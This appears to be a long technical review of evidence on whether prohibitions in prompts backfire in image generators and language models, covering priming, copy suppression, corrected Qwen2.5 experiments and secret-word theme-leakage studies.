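Image generators provide much better evidence for the popular warning. In a typical generator, a network called a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers that guides the picture. If the encoder gives "a room without an elephant" nearly the same numbers as "a room with an elephant", the rest of the system is unlikely to leave the elephant out.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Do not think about pink elephant!*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw an abstract idea without a concrete object, such as despair without a cat or wisdom without a shoe. They checked the pictures by hand and found the forbidden object in 75.54% of cases. They didn't test prompts that left the object out, but few pictures of wisdom would contain a shoe if nobody mentioned one, so the prohibition almost certainly made the object more likely to appear. They also didn't test a plain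 mention such as "wisdom with a shoe", so it is unclear whether "without" reduced the number of shoes at all. Two rewordings that still named the object lowered the rate to 65% and 52%.

To find the cause, they examined CLIP, a widely used text encoder. They compared its vectors for phrases of the form "love not cat" with sums and differences of its vectors for the separate words, using a measure on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average similarity was 0.79 to "love" plus "cat" and only 0.27 to "love" minus "cat". CLIP therefore represents the phrase more like "love and cat" than "love without cat". A small difference between the vectors could still carry the negation, but the pictures suggest that the generator made little use of any such difference.

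Newer tests include a condition that earlier ones lacked, a prompt that doesn't mention the unwanted thing. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) measured how well FLUX-dev, a newer open image generator, kept unwanted things out of its pictures. With the original prompt, the suppression score was 14.38, where higher is better. Adding "without" and the name of the unwanted thing backfired in the strict sense, lowering the score to 3.88. Some of the added phrases produced the thing in pictures that hadn't contained it before.

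*Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that image generators tend to draw bread for "a bakery without bread" but handle "a room without bread" well. Pictures of bakeries usually contain bread, so it could appear without any priming. The success with the room seems to conflict with Hwang and colleagues' results with shoes and cats. One possible reason is that a room already gives the generator plenty to draw, while "wisdom" suggests no particular object, so the prohibited shoe may be the only concrete thing in the prompt.

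For each negation word, Park and colleagues also scored several generators from 0 to 1 on how faithfully their pictures matched the prompts. FLUX.1 averaged 0.66 over six words, compared with 0.46 for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. FLUX.1 scored 0.76 on prompts with "no" but only 0.25 on prompts with "without". The prompts may differ in other ways ("nobody" can only remove people), so these scores can't establish which word is best. They suggest that negation remains unreliable in open generators, but FLUX.1 dates from 2024, and the best commercial generators of 2026 may do better.

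Having a language model rewrite the prompt doesn't always fix the problem. DALL-E 3 uses one to rewrite the user's request before drawing. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, "draw love, without white bear" was rewritten to ask for love "without using any representations of white bears", and the picture contained a white bear. The language model had evidently understood the request, but it kept the prohibition in a form the generator couldn't handle. A rewrite that described only hearts and a sunset would have kept the bear out of the prompt.

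Some generators also accept a separate negative prompt, a second text box for things to leave out. It works by subtraction and doesn't require the encoder to understand "not". The generator starts from random noise and removes a little at each step. Each time, it makes one prediction of the noise from the main prompt and another from the negative prompt, and then moves away from the second:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{neg}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{main}} - \epsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

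Here $w$ is a strength setting greater than 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that naming an elephant adds an amount $e$ to a prediction. If only the negative prompt names it, the result contains $e + w(0 - e) = (1 - w)e$, which is below zero, so the picture moves away from elephants. If both prompts name it, the result contains $e + w(e - e) = e$, and the elephant stays.

That would explain some failures in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024). Its main prompts included sentences like "A pink elephant cannot be seen anywhere", and its negative prompts named the pink elephant again. In the paper's examples, two versions of Stable Diffusion still drew the forbidden animals. These failures were selected, so they don't give a failure rate, but the arithmetic supports naming an unwanted object only in the negative prompt.

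### Training a model on denials

A denial can have a quite different effect in fine-tuning (further training on new text), which changes a model's parameters, than in a prompt. In preliminary experiments following up the 2026 paper *Negation Neglect*, gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, fine-tuned a model on documents that contained false claims. Opening a document with "The document below is false" did little to stop the model from treating the claims as true. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who rejected the claims, worked significantly better at about the same length.

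gabeorosan suspects that models respond better to forms of denial that resemble their original training text. The way training works offers another possible reason. Fine-tuning makes each sentence of the document more probable, and only the first sentence carries the warning. When a user later asks about the subject, the warning is no longer in the context, although the training on the claims has left its mark. In a prompt, the model has the denial and the claim in front of it together.

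Kassner and Schütze had found a related problem in a small artificial setting, where many examples of "not" weren't enough for a model to learn negation until they also trained it to tell true from false. They first trained a version of BERT from scratch on equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It reproduced about 90% of its training sentences, both positive and negative, but got only about 20% of the new ones it had to infer right. After further training on labelling sentences true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly.

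In training, Castricato and colleagues likewise rewarded replies that avoided the forbidden topic. A company that instead fine-tunes its chatbot on documents denying a rumour may teach it the rumour, even if the same denial would work well in a prompt.

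## Priming versus weak suppression inside the model

A model may say a forbidden word because the prohibition named it and so made it more likely, or because the word was already likely and the prohibition didn't lower its probability enough. Suppose a word has a 2% chance of appearing when the prompt doesn't mention it and a 10% chance when the prompt prohibits it. Most of its appearances under the prohibition are then caused by the prohibition itself. If the chance instead falls from 90% to 60%, the prohibition has helped, even though the word appears six times as often as in the first example.

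Priming and weak suppression can also occur together. A fall in a word's probability from 90% to 60% could mean that naming the word raised it to 97% and forbidding the word then lowered it by 37 points. If naming the word causes most of the failures, leaving it out should help. If naming has little effect, leaving the word out loses whatever suppression the prohibition achieved, so the prompt writer would do better to strengthen the instruction or have software check the answers.

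### How failures depend on baseline pull

Rana studied this question in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first version of the results, published in January 2026, contained several errors, so Rana reran every experiment and published a corrected version. The figures below come from the corrected version unless otherwise noted.

The experiment used 2,500 prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as unfinished idioms, factual questions and surreal sentences with a gap. For each prompt, Rana calculated the probability of the expected word without a prohibition ($P_0$, the baseline pull) and with one ($P_1$). The model also wrote 16 answers to each prompt under the prohibition, or 40,000 in total. Rana then fitted a curve that predicts how often the forbidden word appears from its baseline pull:

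$$\text{violation rate} = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

For a word with no baseline pull ($P_0 = 0$), the formula gives $\sigma(-2.95)$, or about 5%. It gives $\sigma(-1.57)$, about 17%, at $P_0 = 0.5$ and $\sigma(-0.19)$, about 45%, at $P_0 = 1$. The table compares the observed rates with the curve's value at the middle of each range.

| Baseline pull | Prompts | Observed violations | Curve at midpoint |
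|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 39% |

The observed rate is less regular than the curve. It barely changes between 0.4 and 0.8, then doubles. About three quarters of the prompts are in the lowest or highest range, so the middle of the curve is based on much less data than its ends.

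If the prohibition had no effect, the violation rate would equal $P_0$. The fitted curve crosses that line at a baseline pull of about 0.06. The prohibition makes the word less likely above this point and more likely below it. The exact crossing point is uncertain because the lowest range combines words with pulls from almost zero to nearly 0.2, and because a curve of this shape can never reach zero.

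The curve implies that a prohibition multiplies the odds of a word with a baseline pull of 1% by about five, and divides the odds of a word with a pull of 90% by about 14. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Even so, the rare word still appears in only about 5% of answers, while the common one appears in 39%. So backfire mostly affects words that the model would hardly ever have said, and most violations involve words that it was already likely to say.

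Rana's task probably makes prohibitions look weaker than they are in ordinary use. A model that must name the capital of France in one word, without using "Paris", has no good answer. It can break the prohibition, give a wrong answer or look for an obscure synonym, and its training to answer correctly may favour breaking the prohibition. A shop's chatbot that must not mention a competitor usually has many acceptable replies, so the 44% violation rate is a poor guide to how often it would mention the competitor.

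### The withdrawn 87.5% figure

In the January version, Rana attributed 87.5% of failures (441 of 504) to priming. The figure came mainly from measurements of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text. Before the model produces a token, its attention heads (small components that work in parallel) assign weights to the earlier tokens. Each head takes more information from tokens with higher weights.

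Rana counted a failure as priming if the forbidden word had more weight than "do not", or if the prohibition had raised the word's probability. In one example, the model had to complete the idiom "By the …" without using "book", and it answered "book". The word "book" in the instruction had a weight of 0.30, and "do not" had 0.11.

This attention pattern can't explain failures unless it is less common in successes, which the January version did not test. The corrected version found the pattern in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. This is unsurprising, because a model has to attend to the forbidden word to avoid it. In the January version, the average weight on the forbidden word was already nearly the same for words with a baseline pull above 0.8, at 0.205 in failures and 0.200 in successes.

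A more direct test is whether $P_1$ is higher than $P_0$. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of the 624 prompts that Rana classed as failures and in 13% of the 1,876 successes, which is about 410 prompts, or 16% of the total. In nearly three quarters of the failures, the prohibition did not raise the word's probability, and the word appeared because it was still likely enough.

In 438 of the 624 failures, the word had at least an 80% chance of appearing even without a prohibition, so naming it can't have been the main reason it was likely.

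The 27% is the rate of backfire, though, not of priming. Rana had no condition that mentioned the word without forbidding it. In the example where a word's probability falls from 90% to 60%, the test finds no rise, even if naming the word undid much of the benefit. The test is also unlikely to detect priming in a word that starts at 99%, because its probability can barely rise.

Sorting prompts into failures and successes creates another problem, because it tends to select as failures the words that are still likely after the prohibition. The January version emphasised that the prohibition had removed 22.8 percentage points from the word's probability in successes and only 5.2 in failures, but some such gap would appear in any experiment. If every word started at 60%, and the prohibition lowered a random half of them to 10% and the other half to 50%, five sixths of the failures would come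 from the words at 50%, with one answer per prompt. The average fall would then be about 17 points in failures and 36 in successes, although nothing about the failing prompts made suppression harder.

Other errors in the January version affected the probabilities. Its example of strong but insufficient suppression was a question about Brazil's currency, in which the prohibition reportedly lowered the probability of "Real" by 0.92, to 0.82. The starting probability would have been 1.74, which is impossible. The calculation had added the probabilities of "Real" and "Real.", although the first already includes cases in which a full stop follows. The corrected method avoids this double counting and checks that no total exceeds 1.

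### What happens in layers 20 to 27

Rana also examined the model's internal calculations to find out where the prohibition takes effect. Qwen2.5-7B processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer adds to those numbers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately and supplies many of the associations the model learned in training. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

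The logit lens applies that final conversion after an earlier layer to estimate what the model would output if it stopped there. In the January version, the forbidden word had a probability below one in 10,000 through layer 20 and rose steeply from layer 21, with or without the prohibition. That calculation processed the last layer incorrectly, so its final values are unreliable, but this error can't explain a rise that begins several layers earlier. The early layers may still contain information about the answer in a form that the final conversion can't use, so low values there don't show that the information is absent.

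Rana then measured how much the two parts of layer 27 added to the forbidden word's logit when the prohibition was in place. The measurements cover the 903 prompts with a baseline pull of at least 0.8.

| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| Successes (465 prompts) | −1.18 | +9.66 |
| Failures (438 prompts) | −0.78 | +12.43 |

In both failures and successes, attention slightly lowered the word's score and the feed-forward network raised it a great deal. The correction changed two of the January findings. The feed-forward contribution had seemed four times as large in failures as in successes, but is now about 1.3 times as large. Attention had seemed to lower the word's score more in failures, which suggested that the prohibition was taking effect but being outweighed. In the corrected figures, attention lowers the score less in failures than in successes. A logit also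 matters only in comparison with the logits of other words, and these figures don't show how much layer 27 added to those.

These measurements describe how the groups differ but don't establish the cause. To test causation, Rana used activation patching. The model processes the same question with and without the prohibition. The researcher then repeats the run with the prohibition, but replaces the numbers the model computed at one layer with those from the run without it. If the forbidden word becomes more likely, the replaced numbers were suppressing it. The table gives the change in the word's probability, in percentage points, for 250 prompts, 50 from each range of baseline pull.

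| Layers replaced (one at a time) | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 1 either way | less than 1 either way |
| 18–19 | up by 1 to 3 | down by 0 to 1 |
| 20–23 | up by 1 to 6 | down by 5 to 14 |
| 24–25 | up by 2 to 7 | down by 14 to 15 |
| 26–27 | up by 24 to 38 | down by 11 to 14 |

Replacing an early layer has little effect, probably because later layers can still use the prohibition elsewhere in the prompt. When the model succeeds in avoiding the word, only replacements at the last two layers cause a large change. The model seems able to suppress the word again after a replacement at layer 25, but seems to have too few layers left to do so after one at layer 26 or 27.

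In failures, removing the prohibition's influence made the forbidden word less likely on average, so in this sample the prohibition had raised the word's probability. Only 27% of failures in the full set involved a rise, but the samples differ. Most failures there had a baseline pull above 0.8, which left little room for a rise. The smaller sample has the same number of prompts from each range of baseline pull, so more of its failures start from a lower probability. A few large rises can also outweigh many small falls in an average.

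The effect in failures begins around layer 20, while the effect in successes becomes large only at layer 26. This would be consistent with information about the named word reaching the answer before the suppression does. However, the groups are again defined by outcome, and all the evidence comes from one model with seven billion parameters, so it is only a hypothesis that other models show the same timing.

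### How much a plain mention raises a word

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) thoroughly tested a condition close to the one Rana left out. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, they placed a short text before a factual question and measured the probability that the model would answer with a word from that text. Sometimes the text was a single random word, as in "Promotion. What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, the mentioned word became more likely even when it had nothing to do with the question. This effect, which they call contextual entrainment, is the simplest form of priming.

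The mention made the words 10 to 100 times as likely, but the absolute rise was usually small because they typically started with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. After a hundredfold rise, a word that started at one in 100,000 still has only a 0.1% chance. But one that started at one in 1,000 could reach 10%, which would matter in a chatbot that answers thousands of people.

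Niu and colleagues traced the effect to particular attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 of them. For questions about capital cities, 36 heads together accounted for most of it. Adding a sentence that named another city before the questions raised that city's average rank among possible next tokens from about 1,757 to about 38. With the 36 heads switched off, it fell back to about 1,290, and the correct answer stayed in first place. Different types of question involved different sets of 30 to 110 heads, so no fixed group does all of the copying.

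Priming also affects whole sentences. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models and found that a sentence in the prompt became more likely as a reply, even when it was false. In six models they examined more closely, the average gain was 2.02 nats per token, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely. Switching off the 2% to 4% of attention heads that mattered for many types of question cut the gain to 1.11 nats, while doing the same to an equal number of random heads left it almost unchanged.

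Training a model to follow instructions did little to reduce this gain, which was 2.11 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 2.14 in the instruction-trained version. Chatbots are therefore probably subject to priming too. But after a distracting sentence, the instruction-trained versions usually gave more correct answers than the base versions, so a rise in a sentence's probability doesn't necessarily change the answer.

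Whether priming weakens in larger models depends on what the prompt mentions. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The table shows how much mentioning a word raises its logit in the smallest and largest models.

| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | 111 million | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
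| A random word ("Calculator.") | 0.82 | 1.97 |
| A related true sentence ("The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.") | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| A false answer ("The capital of Germany is Munich.") | 9.69 | 2.30 |

The larger models were less affected by false or distracting information but copied random words more. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that large models are better at copying in general but also learn to filter out text that conflicts with what they learned in training. A forbidden word is usually related to the task, so the related sentence is the closest match to a prohibition. In the largest model, that sentence still multiplied the odds of the word it mentioned by about 50. However, these are older models without instruction training, and none of the prompts forbade anything.

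Given these results, naming the forbidden word very probably raised its logit in many of Rana's prompts, including those where the prohibition lowered its probability overall. Weak suppression would then mean that "do not" had to counteract priming as well as the model's baseline tendency to produce the word.

### Heads that suppress repeated words

A plain mention can also make a word less likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one attention head in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. The text "All's fair in love and" illustrates what it does:

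1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which is already in the text.
2. The head gives a high weight to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" more likely.

This process accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output across a large sample of ordinary web text. It makes the model more accurate, since people rarely repeat a word just because they recently used it.

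This head lowers the probability of a word that the model is already predicting and that has appeared earlier in the text. It would do the same after "do not say love" and after "I love you". Mann and colleagues describe the head as reducing the probability of "forbidden" tokens, for example after a negative instruction, but nothing in "All's fair in love and" forbids the word "love", and GPT-2 Small was not trained to follow instructions.

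Copying and copy suppression could together produce the pattern in Rana's curve even if the model isn't obeying the prohibition. Copying gives a large relative boost to words that the model was unlikely to say. Copy suppression acts on words that the earlier layers already predict, so it should mainly lower words with a high baseline pull. If so, a prompt that mentioned "Paris" without prohibiting it might also make "Paris" a less likely answer to the question about France.

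One of Liu and Chu's tests roughly indicates how large this effect could be. They put the model's own earlier answer before the question and asked it again, which amounts to mentioning a word the model was already likely to produce, without telling it to avoid the word. Accuracy changed by four percentage points or less in five of six models, rising slightly in most of them, but fell by 27.6 points in the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-9B. The prohibition in Rana's experiment halved the use of the forbidden word, and in most of these models mentioning the answer does not come close to doing that. Nobody ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-7B with Rana's questions, but the most likely explanation for the halving is that the model partly followed the instruction.

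Naming a word many times may not prime it more than naming it a few times. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and then measured its probability in a new clause. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average probability peaked at 0.21 after ten repetitions and fell to 0.16 after thirty. When Wang instead measured the probability right after the repetitions, in three models, it rose and then levelled off. Although none of these prompts forbade the noun, the results suggest that the same mention can appear to prime or suppress a word depending on where in the text a researcher measures its probability.

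### The white bear study and its rebound measure

The main difficulty with *Don't Think of the White Bear*, the 2025 study by Mann and colleagues, is where they took their measurements. Each of their 5,000 prompts names a topic, forbids a noun and continues with filler. The filler is either related to the topic, grammatical text with little content, or a restatement of the surrounding text. They then measured how likely nine open models were to produce the forbidden noun as the next token.

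They express the result as a difference in bits:

$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(\text{forbidden word} \mid \ell) - \text{average of } \log_2 p(\text{forbidden word}) \text{ after the longest filler}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the filler, ranked from 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest). One bit means a doubling of the probability. Mann and colleagues interpret a positive value as ironic rebound, by analogy with Wegner's theory of thought suppression in people.

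The measure can be positive even if the prohibition works. Take the prompt "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." Suppose that without the prohibition, "sheep" would have a probability of one in 1,000 right after the sentence about the farm and one in 16,000 after a thousand tokens of filler, because the farm is then further back in the text. Suppose also that the prohibition halves the first probability to one in 2,000 and has no effect by the end of the filler. The word is then eight times as likely before the filler as after it, so the measure gives a rebound of three bits even though the prohibition made "sheep" less likely.

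This example assumes that the influence of earlier text fades with distance, which is common. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measured how much sentences help to predict later text. About 90% of nearby sentences helped, compared with 55% to 60% of those more than 500 tokens back, with a gradual decline in between. If the named word's influence fades in the same way, the rebound curve should start high and fall towards zero even if "do not" has no effect on the model.

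The published results fit this explanation. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, the rebound fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of filler lengths. According to the abstract, rebound grows with longer filler, but the measure can't show this at the longest lengths because its average there is zero by definition.

Rebound was strongest with filler related to the topic. Mann and colleagues suggest that such filler may activate the same attention heads that amplify the forbidden word. Related words can also make a word more likely without any prohibition. When Wang replaced the repeated noun with words of similar meaning in four models, the original noun had a probability of 1% to 3%, compared with less than 0.1% with no text before the clause. So filler about cows and pigs could make "sheep" more likely with or without a prohibition.

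The prohibition could still have made the forbidden word more likely than no instruction would have, because the rebound curve would look much the same either way. Mann and colleagues defined a second score that could settle this, based on matched prompts without the instruction, but their results section covers only the rebound measure.

GPT-OSS-20B is the exception, with almost no rebound for two types of filler and a negative value for the third. If a recent mention always made a word more likely, this model should have shown the same fading curve as the others. The prohibition may have suppressed the word about as much as the mention primed it, at least while both were recent. This would fit the model's good performance in the game Taboo, where listing the forbidden words greatly raised its success. Mann and colleagues suggest instead that its architecture or its training on synthetic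 data may be responsible. Because they didn't test a plain mention for comparison, the model could also just be responding unusually to their prompts, which lack punctuation and the usual chat format.

Mann and colleagues also looked for the attention heads behind the rebound by switching off heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and recording how the forbidden word's logit changed. About 27% of the heads made the word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. Most of these effects were small, and 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17. In a later abstract, they report that the amplifying heads overpower suppression in earlier layers.

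The amplifying heads may just be copying heads like those Niu and colleagues found in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, where such heads raised the probability of words that the prompt had not forbidden. Some of the suppressing heads may likewise respond to repetition rather than to "do not". Switching off the same heads when the prompt mentions the word without forbidding it would help distinguish these possibilities. If a head lowers the word's probability only when the prompt forbids it, the head probably helps the model obey.

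Switching off one head at a time can also give a misleading estimate of its importance. McDougall and colleagues removed heads that copy a name in GPT-2 Small and found that the heads that suppress copying then had less to suppress and became less active. This accounted for 39% of the model's compensation for the missing heads in that task. A head that strongly amplifies a forbidden word could therefore seem unimportant, because removing it also weakens the suppression that opposed it.

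## Avoiding the word while the theme still shows

In thematic leakage, a model avoids a forbidden word, but the thing it names still influences the reply's topic, imagery or tone. Ramnauth and Scassellati give the example of a model that describes a kitchen without using the word "knife" but writes about cutting boards and chopping. A word filter can't detect this, and a person who reads a single reply can't be sure of it, because a description of a kitchen might mention cutting boards anyway. Detecting it requires comparing the reply with replies to prompts that never mentioned knives.

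### Leakage from a plain mention

A theme can leak from a prompt into the output even when the prompt forbids nothing. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage. When they asked GPT-4o to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a", it answered "school bus driver". They gave 13 models 109 prompts of this kind, along with matching prompts that left out the irrelevant concept, and used software to score how close each completion was in meaning to that concept. Without leakage, the completion of the prompt that mentioned the concept would be the closer of the two about half the time. For GPT-4o, it was closer in 70% to 85% of cases, depending on the scoring software. Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than the versions without that training.

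The model might have been guessing what sort of job a man who likes yellow would choose. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this explanation in *Guilt by Association* with prompts about two different people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. In another test, they asked for the likely gender of someone who had merely encountered something stereotypically female, such as by walking past a cosmetics store. The share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. A named item can therefore affect parts of an answer that have no logical connection to it.

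### The secret-word experiment

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested whether a prohibition stops this kind of leakage. They gave a model a secret word and had it write a story of about 450 words. A reader, by default the same model, then saw two stories and had to say which was written by a model given a particular secret word. The 15 secret words included objects such as "violin", abstract ideas such as "patience", and unremarkable words such as "bracket" and "Tuesday".

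The experiment had five conditions, shown here for "violin".

| Condition | What the writer's prompt contained |
|---|---|
| Silence | "You are a creative writer." |
| Plain mention | "Your word is 'violin'." |
| Prohibition | The secret word, and an order not to mention it, refer to it or hint at it |
| Broad prohibition | The secret word, and an order to avoid all themes, imagery and word choices associated with it |
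| Decoy | The secret word, an order not to mention it or hint at it, and advice to focus on "copper" instead, without mentioning that either |

In the main test, both stories came from the same condition but had different secret words. If the words had no influence on the stories, readers would be right about half the time. But some readers tended to choose the first story. When Holtzman and West showed each pair in only one order, DeepSeek V3.2 chose the first story 76% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 72% of the time. So they showed every pair in both orders. A reader that always chooses the first story is then right once and wrong once, and scores exactly 50%.

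Fifteen stories make 105 pairs. With two target words and two orders, that gives 420 questions per model. This design prevents a preference for the first story from looking like leakage, but it can hide real leakage. A reader with a strong enough preference for the first story will score near 50% even if the two stories are easy to tell apart.

In a second test, the reader compared each secret-word story with stories from the silence condition and tried to pick the one that had the secret word. In a third, the reader saw one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word. The table shows the results for all seven models.

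| Model | Prohibition: two secrets | Prohibition: secret against silence | Prohibition: exact word named | Broad prohibition: two secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 71.1% | 8 of 30 | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 80.2% | 14 of 30 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 69.6% | 13 of 30 | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 74.0% | 8 of 30 | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 59.7% | 1 of 30 | 30.3% |
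| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 48.5% | 0 of 30 | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 41.8% | 1 of 30 | 8.8% |

Under the ordinary prohibition, readers correctly matched words to stories 64% to 79% of the time for five of the seven models, although none of the stories contained its secret word. Some leaks were obvious. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. With "violin", Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a woman who draws a bow across it. In both cases, the reader named the word on the first attempt.

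These percentages are less certain than 420 answers would suggest, because the answers concern only 15 stories. If the secret words had no influence, the "violin" story could by luck be anything from the most to the least violin-like of the 15, so the accuracy for that word could be anything from 0% to 100%. Averaged over 15 words, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of up to about eight percentage points:

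$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{15}}\sqrt{\frac{15^2-1}{12 \cdot 14^2}} \approx 0.08$$

Holtzman and West's significance tests treat the answers as independent, which implies a standard deviation of only 2.4 points. By the stricter calculation, the results for the four models above 70% are still very unlikely to be luck, but Grok 4's 64% is borderline. Two further sets of 15 words, one of random nouns and one of words each model chose itself, support the main finding. The same four models scored between 60% and 78% on both sets.

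### Prohibition compared with mention and silence

Holtzman and West compared the prohibition with a plain mention for five models. After a plain mention, readers matched the stories with 97% to 100% accuracy for four of the models. The prohibition lowered accuracy by 20 to 27 points for Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Sonnet 4.6, and by 57 points for GPT-5.4, from 99% to 42%. For Opus 4.6, accuracy was 78% either way.

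The comparison probably makes the prohibition look more effective than it is. A model given "Your word is 'violin'" before writing a story may well treat the word as an assignment, so the near-perfect scores could reflect both priming and instruction-following. A passing remark about violins would be a more neutral mention and might leak much less. Opus 4.6 may have been less likely to treat the word as an assignment. If so, its 78% would mostly reflect the effect of naming the word, which the prohibition did nothing to reduce. Holtzman and West also write that no story in any condition contained its own secret word. That is surprising for the plain mention, since "Your word is 'violin'" doesn't tell the model to avoid the word.

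Comparing a prohibition with not mentioning the word at all is closer to the choice that prompt writers face. For five models, readers usually judged the story written under the prohibition to be closer to the secret word than a story written without the prohibition. So for most models, the prohibition kept the word out of the story but made its theme more apparent. This fits Rana's finding that prohibitions mainly backfire for words a model was unlikely to use anyway, since few stories would feature a violin if nobody had mentioned one.

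Secrecy itself could explain part of that result. The silence prompt didn't mention secrets, and a model told to keep one might be more likely to write about hidden things. The reader could then pick the right story without noticing anything about violins. The main test rules this out because both writers had a secret.

### Why themes leak more easily than words

A story requires many choices between options that are about equally good, such as whether to set it in an office or an orchestra. Holtzman and West suggest that the secret word influences these choices. A small calculation shows how it could do so without appearing in the story. Suppose that naming "violin" raises the logit of everything related to violins by 1. If the model was equally likely to choose the office and the orchestra, the chance of the orchestra rises from 50% to 73%. The same increase raises the probability of a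 word that had a one in 10,000 chance to just under three in 10,000. The prohibition also names "violin" explicitly, whereas the model has to infer that an orchestra would be a hint.

If this explanation is right, leakage should disappear when the model has few choices to make, and short jokes are an extreme case. Readers scored between 46% and 55% on the jokes for all five models tested. Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and for the other four it told the same library joke it told when it had no secret word. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that their method works, because the score returns to chance when there is nothing to detect. This is a weak check, though, because two identical jokes would give 50% however the test worked.

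Jokes with a setup of three or four paragraphs leaked the secret in some models, with scores of 72% for Sonnet 4.6 and 70% for DeepSeek V3.2. Length alone can't explain the leaks, because only Llama 4 scored clearly above chance (71%) on five-paragraph essays, which were nearly as long as the stories and let the models choose their own topics. When its secret word was "violin", Llama 4 wrote about the power of live music. Holtzman and West suggest that the essay's rigid form left the other models less freedom.

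Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message raised the scores of all five models. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 78% to 94%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 42% to 56%.

Leakage also appeared to grow with model size. Llama models with three and eight billion parameters scored near chance, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Gemma 3 scored 59% with four billion parameters and 83% to 84% with 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West think that larger models make more use of the system prompt and write more varied stories, which leaves more room for influence. But if each model read its own stories, as was the default, the small models may have scored low because they were bad at detecting leakage, rather than because they leaked less. Having one strong model read all the stories would distinguish between these explanations.

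### Accuracy below chance

With the broad prohibition, six of the seven models scored far below 50%, from 30% for Grok 4 down to 9% for GPT-5.4. A story written to avoid violins looked less like a violin story than one written to avoid something else, so readers usually chose the wrong one. Scores this low are very unlikely to be luck, so the secret word still influenced the writing. If it had not, readers would have chosen correctly about half the time.

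Holtzman and West interpret these scores as overcorrection, in which the model goes so far from the forbidden item that the avoidance shows. In their clearest example, Opus 4.6 had to avoid "patience" and wrote about a man who hurls a plate against the kitchen wall and then drives off at over ninety miles an hour.

A model can also score below chance just by doing what it was told. Suppose it never touches the forbidden theme but otherwise writes as usual, and that stories with other secrets touch that theme by accident with probability $q$. The reader then picks the wrong story whenever the other one touches the theme, and guesses the rest of the time. The expected accuracy is

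$$\frac{1-q}{2}$$

If $q$ is 20%, the accuracy is 40%, even though the model has not overcorrected. An accuracy of 25% would require $q$ to be 50%. That is too high for violins, but $q$ could be that high for patience or freedom, because almost any story has something to do with them and the reader only has to find the other story slightly closer to the word. If a theme sometimes comes up by chance, stories that avoid every association with the word will contain fewer than usual, so a model that obeys the broad prohibition can't have an accuracy of 50%.

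Under the broad prohibition, Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those that had to avoid "violin", "copper" and "entropy". When it had to avoid "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Only a reader who knew Sonnet's habit could tell from the hospital story that it was avoiding lighthouses.

To distinguish overcorrection from plain obedience, one could compare the stories with those from the silence condition that happen not to touch the theme. If the two groups look alike, the model has only complied. If smashed plates, for example, are unusually common in the stories about patience, it has overcorrected. Holtzman and West did not make this comparison, so their scores show that the prohibition affected the stories but don't show how strange it made them.

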